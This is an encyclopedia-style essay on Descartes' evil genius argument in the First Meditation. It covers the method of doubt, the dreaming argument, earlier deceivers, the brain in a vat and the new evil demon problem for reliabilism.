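# Descartes' evil genius: the sceptical argument from an undetectable illusion

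## What Descartes was doing in the First Meditation

The evil genius, which some translators call a "malicious demon", is an imaginary deceiver of the utmost power and cunning that the French philosopher René Descartes introduced in *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). At the end of the first of the book's six Meditations, Descartes supposes that this being uses all its energy to deceive him, so that the sky, the earth and his own hands are illusions. The supposition has become the standard argument that nobody knows anything about the external world, meaning everything outside the thinker's mind, including the thinker's body. A sceptic is someone who argues that we lack some kind of knowledge, in this case knowledge of the external world.

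The sceptic's argument has two steps and moves from the third person to the first. We look at a deceived Descartes from outside and judge that he does not know where he is or what is around him. Each of us then asks, "How do I know that I am not in his position?"

Descartes wrote the *Meditations* in the first person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology* (1997), he modelled the book on the spiritual exercises common in Jesuit schools like the one he had attended, and he hoped that each reader would read the "I" as referring to themselves. Unlike the sceptic, he wanted to end with knowledge, and he used doubt to find out where it could begin.

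### Sources of belief, not single beliefs

Descartes opens the First Meditation by observing that he has accepted many falsehoods since he was young and has built other beliefs on them. He thinks he must pull everything down once and start again from the foundations if he wants anything firm and lasting in the sciences. He therefore decides to withhold assent from any opinion that is not entirely certain, just as he would from one that is plainly false. Any reason for doubt will be enough, so he does not have to show that a belief is false.

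Even with so low a bar for rejection, going through his beliefs one by one would take Descartes for ever. Stroud (1984), in *The Significance of Philosophical Scepticism*, explains that the difficulty is more than a shortage of time, because it is unclear that beliefs can be counted. Someone who believes that he went to see a film last night also believes that he went to the movies, and there is no obvious way to settle whether he holds one belief or two. Arithmetic alone would supply an endless series of beliefs, such as that one plus one is two and that one plus two is three. But one can look for a source on which a large class of beliefs depends, and ask how reliable it is. Stroud gives the example of a juror who has ruled out a suspect because the man was in Cleveland, a thousand miles away. If the juror's only ground for believing this is an alibi that turns out to be unreliable, the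 juror must give up the belief too. Descartes examines a source in the same way, but on a larger scale, when he turns to the senses, from which or through which, he says, he has learned everything he has so far accepted as most true.

Descartes had a second reason for doubting all his beliefs at once. In the Replies he published with *Meditations on First Philosophy*, he compares himself to a man who fears that some of the apples in his basket are rotten. The man does best to tip them all out, look at each one, and put back only the sound ones, because a rotten apple would spoil the rest. A false belief left in place can likewise support others and make them look sounder than they are. The comparison also shows that the rejection is temporary, since Descartes expects to restore many of his beliefs.

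### Conviction and perfect knowledge

A belief can go back in the basket only if it counts as knowledge in Descartes' strict sense. He explained that sense in a letter to his follower Regius on 24 May 1640, which appears in the *Selected Correspondence of Descartes* (2013). He wrote that you are merely convinced of something when there remains some reason that might lead you to doubt it, and that you know it when your conviction rests on a reason so strong that no stronger reason can ever shake it. His Latin word for this knowledge is *scientia*, and commentators call it perfect knowledge.

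A case in the letter shows how demanding the definition is. Suppose you once deduced a conclusion from principles you clearly understood, and today you remember the conclusion but no longer have the reasoning in mind. You can then wonder whether your nature makes you go wrong even in the most evident matters. Descartes holds that if you can't answer this doubt, you never strictly knew the conclusion and were only convinced of it, even when you deduced it. Nothing went wrong in the deduction, and the conclusion may well be true, but a doubt you could raise and not answer is enough to keep it from being perfect knowledge. He believed that the answer lies in knowing that God exists and is no deceiver.

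We judge everyday knowledge by a different standard. Stroud's juror re-examines the alibi and the witnesses who support it, finds them reliable, and is satisfied. If the juror later decides that nobody ever knew the man was in Cleveland, it will be for a specific reason, such as that the suspect's friends invented the story. Nobody on the jury asks whether human beings might be made in such a way that they are wrong about everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Descartes also recognised more than one standard, since he credits expert geometers with achievements that English translators usually call knowledge, while holding that those achievements may fall short of perfect knowledge. The entry adds that this is hard to settle because he did not write in English.

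A reason for doubt can deprive someone of perfect knowledge of a thing without affecting their everyday knowledge of it. Readers of the First Meditation have not always distinguished the two. After giving his reasons for doubt, Descartes still calls his old opinions "very probable" and says that it is much more reasonable to believe them than to deny them. Stroud goes further than the text when he says that Descartes ends the Meditation without a single good reason for his beliefs about his surroundings, and so without any knowledge of them. A sceptic would need more than Descartes offers here to show that nobody knows, in the ordinary sense, that there is a fire in the room.

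### The order of the doubts

Descartes begins with errors of the senses. They sometimes deceive us about things that are very small or far away, and he says it is prudent never to trust completely what has deceived us even once. This would be a poor case against the senses on its own, though some readers take it to be his whole case. A square tower can look round from a distance, but that is a reason to be careful about distant towers. Stroud gives the example of a car that has started every morning for two years in mild weather at sea level and then fails to start on a freezing mountain top. The failure does not show that its owner should never again trust it to start at home. Descartes sees this problem at once, and replies to himself that he cannot seem to doubt some other things he learned from the senses, such as that he is sitting by the fire in a winter robe, holding a piece of paper.

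Descartes chooses his example carefully. He is sitting by the fire, the paper is neither small nor distant, the light is good enough to write by, and he is paying attention. Stroud reads Descartes as taking this to be the best position anyone can be in to learn about the world through the senses. On this reading, if the senses cannot give him knowledge there, they cannot give him knowledge anywhere else, so his conclusion about this case applies to all the others. Similarly, a proof about one isosceles triangle holds for every isosceles triangle if it uses nothing peculiar to the one drawn. Stroud is cautious about whether the fireside case really is representative, and he calls that question the key to the whole problem of the external world.

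What could count against so good a case? Descartes thinks for a moment of madmen who believe that they are pumpkins or have bodies of glass, and drops the thought, since he would seem no less mad if he took them as his model. But every night he sleeps, and in his dreams he has experiences as strange as theirs, as well as perfectly ordinary ones. Often he has been convinced that he was sitting by the fire in his robe when he was lying undressed in bed. The dreaming argument goes like this:

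1. Any sensory experience that I think I have while awake, I can also think of myself as having while asleep.
2. So nothing in my present experience is a sure sign that I am awake.
3. Unless I can exclude the possibility that I am dreaming, I do not perfectly know anything that depends on my being awake.
4. So I do not perfectly know that I am sitting by the fire.

One natural objection is that waking life is more vivid and orderly than any dream. Descartes raises it himself, shaking his head, stretching out his hand and noting how distinct it all is, but then he recalls that similar thoughts have deceived him in his sleep. A subtler objection is that the argument undermines itself. To say that dreams resemble waking experiences, one must already have sorted experiences into the two kinds, yet the argument concludes that nobody can do this reliably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy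 answers this from Descartes' own summary in the Sixth Meditation, on which the first line above is modelled. The premise concerns what I *think of* as waking and what I *think of* as dreaming. Everyone draws that distinction, though not necessarily correctly. The reply seems right, and accepting it does not weaken the argument.

The same entry distinguishes two conclusions that one might draw from dreams. The first is that at any given moment I may be dreaming. The second is that what I call waking may never put me in touch with external objects. I do not believe that such objects produce what I seem to see in sleep, so why believe that they produce what I seem to see when awake? The entry finds good evidence in the text for this more radical doubt, but acknowledges that most interpreters do not read Descartes as making it a separate argument. Even if any one experience could be a dream,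 it does not follow that all of them could be dreams together, and only if they could is it possible that there is no external world.

In the First Meditation Descartes allows that some things survive the doubt about dreaming. A painter who invents a siren or a satyr mixes the limbs of real animals, and even one who invented something wholly new would need real colours. In the same way, he suggests, dream images must be composed of something real, at least such general features as extension, shape, number, place and time. Physics, astronomy and medicine become doubtful because they deal with composite things, but arithmetic and geometry deal with the simplest and most general things and hardly depend on whether those things exist in nature. Two and three make five whether he is awake or asleep, and a square has no more than four sides.

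To cast doubt even on simple arithmetic, Descartes considers a being powerful enough to make him go wrong every time he adds two and three. The evil genius comes from this thought.

### Doubt as a method

Descartes did not seriously doubt that the world exists. In the Synopsis he writes that no one of sound mind has ever seriously doubted that there is a world and that human beings have bodies. He offers proofs of these things in the Sixth Meditation, but says they are valuable because examining them shows that they are less firm than our reasons for believing in our own minds and in God, not because they establish what nobody doubted. He raises the doubts to draw this comparison and to answer them. When the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes complained that the material was old, Descartes replied that he could no more have left it out than a medical writer could leave out the description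 of a disease he means to treat.

He also kept the doubt out of practical life. He says in the First Meditation that the doubt can do no harm, because for the present he is concerned with knowledge and not with action. He adds in the Second Replies that in practical life we cannot always wait even for probabilities, and must sometimes choose among options we know nothing about and then hold to the choice. Elsewhere he says that if someone refused all food because he was not certain it was free of poison, we would rightly think him insane.

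The American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce argued in *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868) that Cartesian doubt is self-deception. We cannot begin with complete doubt, he wrote, because we start with prejudices that it does not occur to us to question, and a maxim telling us to doubt them will not remove them. He also thought the method was a useless detour, like travelling to Constantinople by way of the North Pole, since no follower of it will rest until he has formally recovered every belief he formally gave up. Peirce accepted that people come to doubt things in the course of their studies, but said that they then have a positive reason. He concluded that in philosophy we should not pretend to doubt what we do not doubt "in our hearts".

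This is partly unfair as a description of Descartes' procedure. He never asks anyone to doubt on the basis of a maxim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to a passage in which he says that we need some reason for doubting before we can decide to doubt, and that he put forward the principal reasons in the First Meditation for this purpose. He does openly pretend at one point, when he resolves to treat his old opinions as false for a time. They keep coming back through habit, even after he has found grounds for doubting them, and he wants to counterbalance that habit. This does not commit him to believing their opposites. The Jesuit Pierre Bourdin read him that way and concluded that he would have to affirm and deny the same things in turn. Descartes replied that he meant only to withhold belief from doubtful propositions, just as he does from false ones.

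Scholars still disagree about how sincere the doubt is. In *Cabbage à la Descartes*, Curry (2016) lists many readers who regard it as in some way artificial, from Descartes' contemporaries Mersenne and Gassendi to Harry Frankfurt and Janet Broughton. Curry argues against them that Descartes wanted his readers actually to suspend their beliefs, "in the marketplace as well as the library". This is difficult to reconcile with Descartes' remark to Gassendi that it would be foolish not to trust our senses in organising our lives, although Curry is right that in the next sentence Descartes asks us to reject the same beliefs in all seriousness when the inquiry is about complete certainty. The dispute matters less for the sceptical argument than one might expect, because whether a belief amounts to knowledge does not depend on whether anyone can give it up. Stroud's juror can ask whether she knows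 that the suspect was in Cleveland, and find that she does not, while still believing that he was there.

Peirce's demand for a *positive* reason is harder to meet. Dreams supply one, of a sort, since Descartes has woken from dreams that fooled him, but he has never found an evil genius deceiving him. *Descartes' Sceptical Argument* similarly objects that the First Meditation depends on disputable commitments, including the treatment of mathematics as the model for all knowledge and a notion of "reasons for doubt" broad enough to include mere possibilities. Descartes answered Bourdin that a reason for doubt may itself be doubtful and still be valid until we find something certain with which to set it aside. That is fair given his definition of perfect knowledge as a conviction that nothing could shake, since a possibility he has not excluded could still shake it. But he gives no argument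 in the First Meditation that a bare possibility also takes away everyday knowledge.

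## How the deceiver scenario is built

Descartes introduces a deceiver twice near the end of the First Meditation, first as God and then as the evil genius. He has long believed that an all-powerful God made him. He asks how he knows that this God has not arranged things so that there is no earth, no sky, no extended thing, no shape and no place, while all of these appear to him just as they do now. He also worries that, since other people sometimes go wrong about things they think they know perfectly, he may go wrong every time he adds two and three or counts the sides of a square.

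Descartes considers the objection that a supremely good God would not allow this. He replies that if God's goodness ruled out making a creature who is always wrong, it should also rule out making one who is sometimes wrong, and he himself is certainly sometimes wrong. This gives him a reason for doubt, which is all he needs in the First Meditation, but it is weak as a proof because a good creator might have a reason to permit some errors but not total error. Descartes came to think so too, and Scribano (2017), in *Divine Deception in Descartes' Meditations*, points out that he devotes the Fourth Meditation to arguing that human error is compatible with a truthful God.

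Descartes introduces the evil genius after this argument, once he has concluded that he can raise a doubt about every one of his former beliefs. He uses it to counterbalance his habit of believing them. He supposes that the evil genius, and not God, is deceiving him. He resolves to treat the sky, the air, the earth, colours, shapes and sounds as dreams that this being uses to trap him, and to think of himself as having no hands, eyes, flesh, blood or senses. Unlike the deceiving God, which is a possibility he cannot exclude, the evil genius is a supposition he adopts deliberately and for a time.

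### What stays the same and what changes

In both passages Descartes keeps the appearances fixed and changes what causes them. He still seems to see the fire and feel the paper, but neither exists. In the Second Meditation he extends the supposition to the past by assuming that nothing his "lying memory" represents ever existed. He may seem to remember putting on his robe that morning, although there was never a robe.

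The scenario still includes a victim and a deceiver. The victim must exist because a deceiver needs someone to deceive, and Descartes soon concludes that he exists for as long as he is thinking. The deceiver must exist too, so there is still something outside Descartes' mind, though it is nothing like the world of bodies he believes in.

Philosophers use the term "sceptical scenario" for a situation in which a person's experiences are just as they are now, but most of the person's beliefs about the world are false or unfounded. They often call the situation in which things are as they seem the good case, and the matching situation of deception the bad case. According to Leitz (2022), in *The Genealogy of Demonology*, some broad or important class of things that are true in our world must be false in the scenario, and there must be no evidence that distinguishes the scenario from our world.

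No evidence could tell Descartes which case he is in. Suppose he drops his paper into the fire as a test. In the good case the paper burns and he sees it blacken, while in the bad case he has exactly the same experience but there is nothing to burn. If he asks a friend to confirm what happened, he hears a voice agreeing with him, which is another experience of the kind he was trying to check. He learns the result of any test only through how things appear to him, and they appear the same in both cases. This doesn't depend on the evil genius's skill, because the bad case is defined as one in which everything seems just as it does now. If the evil genius let something slip, Descartes would be in a different case.

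Ordinary dreams fall short of an undetectable illusion. Leitz cites lucid dreamers, who realise during a dream that they are dreaming. They can often push a hand through a solid object, and they cannot get stable information from a clock or turn the lights on and off. We can imagine a dream in which clocks keep time and everything else behaves as it does in waking life, but our actual dreams give us no reason to think such a dream is possible.

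Leitz also states the point about evidence in terms of probability. Let D be the bad case, G the good case that matches it, and e any experience. Since the experiences are the same in both, P(e | D) = P(e | G). Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives:

P(D | e) / P(G | e) = [P(e | D) / P(e | G)] × [P(D) / P(G)]

The first fraction on the right equals one, so the experience does not change the odds between the two cases. Leitz compares being in the bad case with not being in it, which is too broad, because someone who is not deceived might be having quite different experiences. The equation holds for a pair of cases matched in experience. It does not fix the starting odds, so a person who thinks deception wildly improbable can go on thinking so, but will need a reason that does not come from how things have looked so far. The calculation also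 assumes that a person's evidence consists entirely of how things seem, which some philosophers deny.

### Why a weak maker will do as well

Descartes gives the evil genius the utmost power, but he says the doubt does not depend on that power. Some people, he writes, would rather deny that so powerful a God exists than believe that everything else is uncertain. He lets them treat God as a fiction and attribute his own existence to fate, chance or a continuous chain of events. But error is an imperfection, so the less power they attribute to whatever made him, the more likely he is to be so imperfect that he is always wrong. He repeats the argument in the *Principles of Philosophy*, where he adds the possibility that we owe our existence to ourselves.

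Lex Newman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concludes that the evil genius is only one of several stories that can raise the same doubt, which is that our minds may be defective. This seems right as a reading of Descartes, but the argument from weakness supports one kind of error better than another. A feeble or blind cause might well produce a creature with poor eyesight or little ability at arithmetic. It is harder to see why such a cause would be *likely* to produce a lifetime of orderly appearances with no bodies behind them. Chance could conceivably do it, and Descartes has to exclude even that possibility to have perfect knowledge. But he also claims that error becomes more probable as the cause gets weaker, and this is plausible only for errors that come from faulty minds.

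The French philosopher Pierre Gassendi, who wrote the fifth set of objections to the *Meditations*, thought Descartes did not need a deceiver. *Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies* (2006) presents their exchange in modern English. Gassendi asks why Descartes did not simply call his previous knowledge uncertain and point to "the darkness of the human mind or the weakness of our nature". It seemed to him that by treating everything as false, Descartes was acquiring a new prejudice instead of giving up an old one.

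Descartes replies that hearing that our nature is weak does not help us correct our errors, since this amounts to saying that we make mistakes because we are apt to go wrong. He finds it more useful to consider the circumstances in which we may go wrong. As for the new prejudice, he says that we straighten a curved stick by bending it the other way. Astronomers imagine an equator and a zodiac in the sky, and geometers add new lines to their figures, because these fictions help them find the truth.

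Descartes has the stronger argument in this exchange. Someone can agree that human beings are fallible and still be sure that there is a fire in front of them, because general fallibility does not show how *this* belief could be wrong. The deceiver scenario shows how it could be wrong without the believer noticing any difference. But the reason for doubt does not depend on a deceiver, as Descartes' own argument about a weaker maker shows.

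### Errors about bodies and errors in reasoning

The deception can be narrow or wide. In the narrow version, Descartes has false beliefs about bodies but reasons as well as ever. If he seems to see smoke filling the room and infers that the chimney is blocked, his inference is sensible, although there is neither smoke nor chimney. In the wide version, his reasoning is faulty too, so he makes mistakes even when adding two and three. This wider doubt may also affect the sceptic's own reasoning, but the sceptic's case against knowledge of the external world needs only the narrow version.

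To explain how the deceiver could make Descartes wrong about two plus three, some interpreters appeal to a doctrine he set out in letters of 1630, that God freely created the truths of mathematics and could have made them different. Scribano argues that Descartes does not have this doctrine in mind in the First Meditation. Descartes never mentions it in the *Meditations*, and he allows that mere chance might have made him liable to constant error, whereas only an infinite power could decide what is true in mathematics. On Scribano's reading, the deceiver needs power over the mind, not over the truth. Two and three still make five, but the deceiver makes something false seem evident to Descartes.

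Descartes cannot doubt that two and three make five while he has the sum clearly in view. But he can doubt the faculty he used to work it out, and so doubt the answer indirectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a defective calculator, which casts doubt on all its answers at once.

Scholars disagree about whether the two scopes belong to two deceivers. The French historian Henri Gouhier argued in 1937 that they do. He took the deceiving God to be a real intellectual difficulty that remains until metaphysics removes it, and the evil genius to be a device used only for the duration of an exercise. Newman thinks a second deceiver is a needless complication. He says that the deceiver has supreme power and lacks goodness in both passages, and that Descartes hesitates over the name in the Second Meditation, writing of "a God, or whatever I may call him". This last piece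 of evidence is not strong, because Descartes is asking there whether some God puts his thoughts into him, and he turns to the deceiver only several lines later.

What each deceiver does is better evidence that there are two of them. Forsman observes in *Teresa's Demons* that mathematics is missing from the list of things the evil genius deceives Descartes about. When the doubt about arithmetic returns in the Third Meditation, Descartes attributes it to "some God" who might have given him a faulty nature. Scribano finds the same division in the Spanish philosopher Francisco Suárez, whose *Disputationes metaphysicae* Descartes certainly knew. Suárez argues that an evil angel cannot force the mind to accept a falsehood, so a person can always withhold assent, and that God could force it but is too good to do so. Descartes likewise says that he can refuse to assent to anything false, however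 powerful the evil genius may be.

The disagreement is partly about how powerful the evil genius is. Most translators render the Latin phrase *summe potens* as "of the utmost power" or similar, but Ian Johnston uses "omnipotent". Kennington (2004), in *The Finitude of Descartes' Evil Genius*, reports that the leading scholars of recent decades, including Gouhier, all took God and the evil genius to be equally omnipotent, and so never asked whether they cast doubt on different things. There is good reason to ask, but not a conclusive one, because Descartes also says that under the evil genius he may be unable to know any truth at all. The answer makes no difference to the argument about the external world, since either deceiver could make it seem that there is an earth and a sky when there is neither.

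### Earlier deceivers

Philosophers had imagined a deceiver of this kind before Descartes. In 1277 the bishop of Paris condemned propositions that seemed to limit God's power. According to Forsman, this encouraged philosophers to ask how God might intervene in human knowledge. William of Ockham, an English philosopher of the early fourteenth century, held that God could give someone a direct awareness of an object that does not exist, but that the person would still correctly judge that it did not exist. His followers Robert Holcot and Adam Wodeham held instead that the person could not tell this awareness from awareness of a real object, and would wrongly judge that the object was there.

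That already has the structure of Descartes' scenario, at least for a single object. Several writers went further and allowed that God could deceive us on a global scale. Forsman counts the French philosopher Nicholas of Autrecourt among them. Holcot added that God might do this for our benefit, as parents sometimes lie to their children. Leitz argues that the medieval authors did not devise these cases to support scepticism, and that sceptics adopted them only after Descartes.

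Demons had less power than God in this tradition. Thomas Aquinas held that they could act directly on the senses and the imagination but not on the intellect or the will, and that they had to work with images already stored in the mind. A demon could make someone see a golden mountain, but only if that person had already seen gold and mountains. Descartes' evil genius needs no stored images and can make bodies appear to someone who has never encountered one.

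A closer model may be *The Interior Castle*, a guide to meditation by the Spanish nun Teresa of Ávila, published in 1588. Teresa describes the soul as a castle of many rooms, where demons try to stop the meditator from moving inwards. Mercer (2016), in *Descartes' debt to Teresa of Ávila*, finds the same sequence in this book and Descartes' *Meditations*. The meditator gives up old beliefs, the beliefs return, a deceiver halts progress, and the meditator turns to self-knowledge. Mercer's evidence that Descartes knew Teresa's ideas is circumstantial. His Jesuit teachers admired her, the Church beatified her in 1614 while he was still at school, and his friend Marin Mersenne thought highly of her work. Forsman also thinks that she influenced him, but acknowledges that there is no direct evidence that he read the book. Agoff (2024), in *Teresa of Ávila and René Descartes on Infused Contemplation*,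 argues that the book was probably not a source, because the two authors differ too much in method and philosophy.

The parallel between Teresa and Descartes is weakest in the role of the deceiver. Teresa's demons reinforce the meditator's old beliefs by making honour, friends and worldly pleasures look attractive and almost eternal, so that the meditator wants to go back to them. Descartes invents his evil genius to make his old beliefs less attractive. Teresa's meditator is also mistaken about what is valuable, not about whether there is an earth or a sky. Even if Descartes took from her the idea of putting a demon into a meditation, the idea of a deception that its victim cannot detect is closer to Holcot and Wodeham.

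### The brain in a vat

Many philosophers now use a version without a supernatural being, in which scientists remove a person's brain, keep it alive in a vat, and stimulate it electrically to produce the experiences of an ordinary life. Hilary Putnam made the example famous in 1981, but he used it to argue for a view about what gives our thoughts their content, not to defend scepticism. In Leitz's version, researchers in the next century give brains the experiences and false memories of today's graduate students. All the brains falsely believe that they have hands.

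The brain-in-a-vat story is easier to take seriously for readers who do not believe in demons. Doctors have already produced vivid hallucinations by stimulating the brain, and Leitz mentions a patient who saw a train station in his own neighbourhood. The vat story also avoids the objection that an all-powerful deceiver is impossible because the idea of unlimited power makes no sense.

The vat scenario, however, puts less in doubt than Descartes did. Its victim is a brain in a laboratory, so the victim is right that bodies exist and may be right about much of physics and anatomy, whereas Descartes supposes that there is no extended thing at all. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman, who described a similar case in 1973, restored some of this doubt by adding that having a brain might itself be part of the myth. The usual story also leaves the victim able to add two and three, because the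 scientists supply false experiences but do not interfere with reasoning.

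## The first step: the deceived Descartes does not know where he is

Suppose the evil genius is deceiving Descartes. Descartes believes that he is sitting by a fire, and would say that he can see it and feel its warmth, but there is no fire. Almost everyone, including people who think scepticism is absurd, would say that he doesn't know he is sitting by a fire.

The quickest explanation of the victim's ignorance is that nobody can know something false. Lehrer and Cohen (1983), in *Justification, Truth, and Coherence*, treat his lack of knowledge as "a simple consequence" of the falsity of his beliefs about what he perceives. Some philosophers deny that a lifelong victim's beliefs would be mostly false, but even if his belief that there is a fire is false, this explanation is incomplete.

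### Why a true belief would not be enough

Stroud argues that falsehood is not the real reason a dreamer lacks knowledge. He borrows a story from the English philosopher G. E. Moore about a Duke of Devonshire who dreamt that he was making a speech in the House of Lords, and woke to find that he was. If people believe what they dream, the Duke had a true belief about where he was and what he was doing. But he did not know it until he woke up, because his belief matched the fact only by coincidence.

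We can change the story of the evil genius in the same way. One evening it gives Descartes the usual experience of a fire and, on a whim, also puts a real fire in front of him. His belief that there is a fire is now true. But the fire's light and heat do not affect his experience. The evil genius produces it just as it did the night before, when there was nothing there. If the evil genius put the fire out or replaced it with something else, Descartes would still seem to see a fire. His belief is true by luck, so we should say that he does not know there is one.

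It is harder to say what kind of connection he would need. Stroud considers a sleeper who dreams that a shutter is banging because a shutter really is banging. The banging causes the sleeper's belief, but Stroud thinks the sleeper still does not know that the shutter is banging. He finds it hard to say exactly why, but suggests it is because the sleeper is not awake. Another explanation is that the belief is still true largely by luck, since the same noise could have produced a dream about gunfire, and the sleeper could have had the same dream on a silent night. Similarly, the evil genius might see a real fire and decide to show one to Descartes. The fire would then be one cause of Descartes' belief, but only because the genius happened to choose that illusion.

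We could be less sure that Descartes does not know where he is if the evil genius made it a rule to show him a fire when, and only when, there was one in front of him, and did the same for everything else. The genius would then hardly be a deceiver, and more like an unusual sense organ. We can be confident that Descartes does not know where he is as long as his experiences do not depend in any regular way on his surroundings.

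Stroud also notices that people can know things while they are dreaming them. A man may dream that he is working out his income tax and that seven times nine is sixty-three. He does know that seven times nine is sixty-three, but not because he is dreaming it. A sleeping physicist likewise knows a good deal about the world. More exactly, then, Descartes does not know about the fire *on the basis of* the experiences that the evil genius gives him. If it had captured him only last night, he might still know many things that he had learned before. A lifelong victim has no such earlier knowledge, but even he knows that he exists and how things appear to him, so the first step concerns only his knowledge of the external world.

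### A judgement from outside

We have information Descartes lacks, so we can judge that he does not know where he is. We know from the story that there is no fire, or that the fire has nothing to do with his experience. If we could tell him this and he believed us, he would stop trusting what he seems to see. So he cannot reach our verdict in the way we do while the deception is working.

The judgement is also conditional: if the evil genius is deceiving Descartes, he does not know that he is sitting by a fire. This does not imply that anyone has ever been in this position. Stroud makes the same point about dreaming. When Descartes recalls that dreams have often fooled him, he seems to rely on knowledge of his own past, which is the sort of knowledge his argument puts in doubt. Stroud replies that Descartes needs only two thoughts: that he could be dreaming now, and that if he were, he would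 not know that he was by the fire. Someone who had never dreamt could have both thoughts. Likewise, we can accept the conditional about the evil genius without evidence that it exists, so Peirce's demand for a positive reason to doubt does not count against this step.

The claim that Descartes does not know where he is if he is deceived is easy to confuse with the much stronger claim that he does not know where he is if he might be deceived. The first claim does not by itself establish the second, just as "If the bridge is closed, I will not get home tonight" may be true when "If the bridge *might* be closed, I will not get home tonight" is false. Stroud therefore treats it as a separate question whether Descartes must know that he is not dreaming in order to know that there is a fire.

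### Whether the victim is at least reasonable

The deceived Descartes is ignorant of where he is even though he is careful. He looks closely, stretches out his hand, and considers whether he might be asleep. Many philosophers would say that his belief in the fire, though false, is justified, which means roughly that he is right to hold it. This judgement has caused problems for a theory of justification that otherwise seems well suited to resisting the sceptic.

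The theory is reliabilism, which the American philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. Under reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, such as eyesight in good light but not guesswork. As Lehrer and Cohen point out, the bare possibility of an evil genius does not undermine this theory. It shows that our ways of forming beliefs could be unreliable, but if they are reliable, our beliefs are justified.

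The trouble comes when we ask about the victim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* sets out the argument like this:

1. Someone whom a demon deceives, and whose experiences match ours, is no less justified in his beliefs than we are in ours.
2. The processes that produce his beliefs are wholly unreliable.
3. So a belief can be justified even if an unreliable process produced it.

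Philosophers call this the *new* evil demon problem because the old one is how we know that no demon is deceiving us, whereas here we grant that we know a great deal and ask how to assess someone whom a demon does deceive. According to Graham, in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, Stewart Cohen discovered the problem as a graduate student, and a note to his 1983 paper with Lehrer states that Cohen was responsible for the criticism of reliabilism.

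The argument depends mainly on its first premise. Lehrer and Cohen support it by saying that when we call a belief justified, we are assessing how well someone has pursued the goal of believing what is true. The victim has pursued that goal as well as we have, since he has experiences like ours and reasons from them as we do. In a 1984 paper, Cohen added that people whose beliefs fit their evidence are not responsible for facts they had no way of knowing.

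Graham traces the problem to two attractive ideas. One is that perceptual experience always gives some justification for believing what it seems to show. The other is that justification must be a reliable route to truth. Descartes could accept both in the end, because he thought God would not let our senses mislead us systematically when we had no means of correcting them. Someone who thinks perception is reliable but could have been unreliable has to give up or weaken one of the two.

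Goldman tried to keep a form of both. In 1986 he suggested that a process need only be reliable in "normal worlds", meaning possible situations that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. Perception is reliable in those situations, so the victim's beliefs count as justified. Goldman gave this up two years later, partly because of Cohen's imagined creatures, who detect their surroundings by clairvoyance waves as accurately as we do by light. Their beliefs seem justified, although clairvoyance does not work in any world we would count as normal. Goldman then distinguished strong justification, which requires a process that is reliable where the believer is, from weak justification, which a blameless person can have without such a process. The victim has the weak kind. The American philosopher Laurence BonJour objected that this does not capture the intuition that the victim is at least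 as justified as we are.

Graham's own solution depends on the function of perception. A heart that surgeons keep beating in a dish pumps no blood, but it may be working as a heart should. Similarly, a brain in a vat can form beliefs the way human perception is supposed to, and Graham counts this as a first grade of justification. Higher grades require normal surroundings. The proposal is plausible for a human brain, whose perceptual system acquired its function by getting things right in the past. It is less helpful for the victim Descartes describes, who may never have had a body or senses and so may have no such past. Graham, however, doubts that a mind without a body is possible.

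Other reliabilists, including Jack Lyons and Thomas Senor, deny the first premise. They say that the victim's beliefs are unjustified because they have no chance of being true, although they usually allow that he is rational. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how to use the word "justified". Not everyone shares the intuition behind the premise. Egeland (2018), in *The demon that makes us go mental*, defends it but cites experiments by John Turri in which people without philosophical training tended to make judgements that favour the other side. Egeland replies that expert intuitions should count for more, but this reply is weakened by the experts' disagreement with one another.

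### Justified or only excused

The British philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that a belief is fully justified only if it is knowledge. He says the victim seems justified because we confuse a justification with an excuse. He compares the victim to a competent surgeon who kills a patient because a lab technician with a grievance has switched the labels on two bottles. The surgeon has a "cast-iron excuse" for killing the patient but no justification. The victim likewise has an excuse for his false beliefs, because he mistakes them for knowledge, but he has not done as well as someone who knows.

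Cohen and Comesaña (2013), in *Williamson on Gettier Cases and Epistemic Logic*, argue that the surgeon has an excuse because it was *rational* for him to believe that he was giving the right medicine. Merely believing it would not be enough, since a careless surgeon who assumes that the nearest bottle is the right one believes it too, and we blame him. Similarly, someone who believes that it will rain because of a Ouija board may think that he knows it, and that does not excuse him. If the victim's excuse is like the surgeon's, it depends on his being rational, and Cohen and Comesaña say that to be rational in believing something is to have a genuine kind of justification. They do not think that every excuse requires rationality. A surgeon who took the wrong bottle because of a minor stroke would also have an excuse.

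They also deny that doing less well means being less justified. Suppose two people shoot at a terrorist who is about to blow up a school, and one of them misses through no fault of her own. The other does better, because he stops the attack, but he is no better justified in shooting.

Williamson later replied that we can be disposed to follow a rule even when we fail to follow it. Suppose the rule is to believe only what you know. The victim breaks it, but he is generally disposed to follow it, and he believes what someone with that disposition would believe in his situation. The person who trusts a Ouija board does not believe what someone with that disposition would. Williamson can therefore explain why only the victim has an excuse without saying that his false beliefs are rational.

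Cohen and Comesaña, in *Rationality and Truth*, answer with an example that Williamson discusses. Something scrambles a woman's brain so that she reasons fallaciously to a conclusion that she has strong evidence against. Williamson regards this as another sceptical scenario, in which she still has the right dispositions. But Cohen and Comesaña are not tempted to call her rational, and they conclude that such dispositions cannot explain why the ordinary victim seems rational. The narrow and wide versions of Descartes' scenario differ in the same way, since the victim reasons well in the narrow version and badly in the wide one, though he is no more to blame in the wide one.

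Williamson's view also has awkward results outside sceptical scenarios. If false beliefs are never rational, you are irrational to think your car keys are where you left them when your child has taken them while you were in the shower. This is a good reason to side with Cohen and Comesaña about rationality. But they accept that a false belief is incorrect, and Williamson could still reserve "justified" for beliefs without that fault.

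Lehrer and Cohen had already allowed for two senses of "justification". The first, which they call personal justification, depends on everything a person actually accepts, and Descartes has it. The second has to survive the removal of the person's errors. If we remove Descartes' belief that his senses are reliable, he has little left to support his belief in the fire, so he lacks the second kind. Philosophers still disagree about whether excuses can explain the intuition. Madison criticises the idea in *On Justifications and Excuses*, while *Justification, excuse, and dispositions to follow norms* (2026) defends a version of it based on dispositions.

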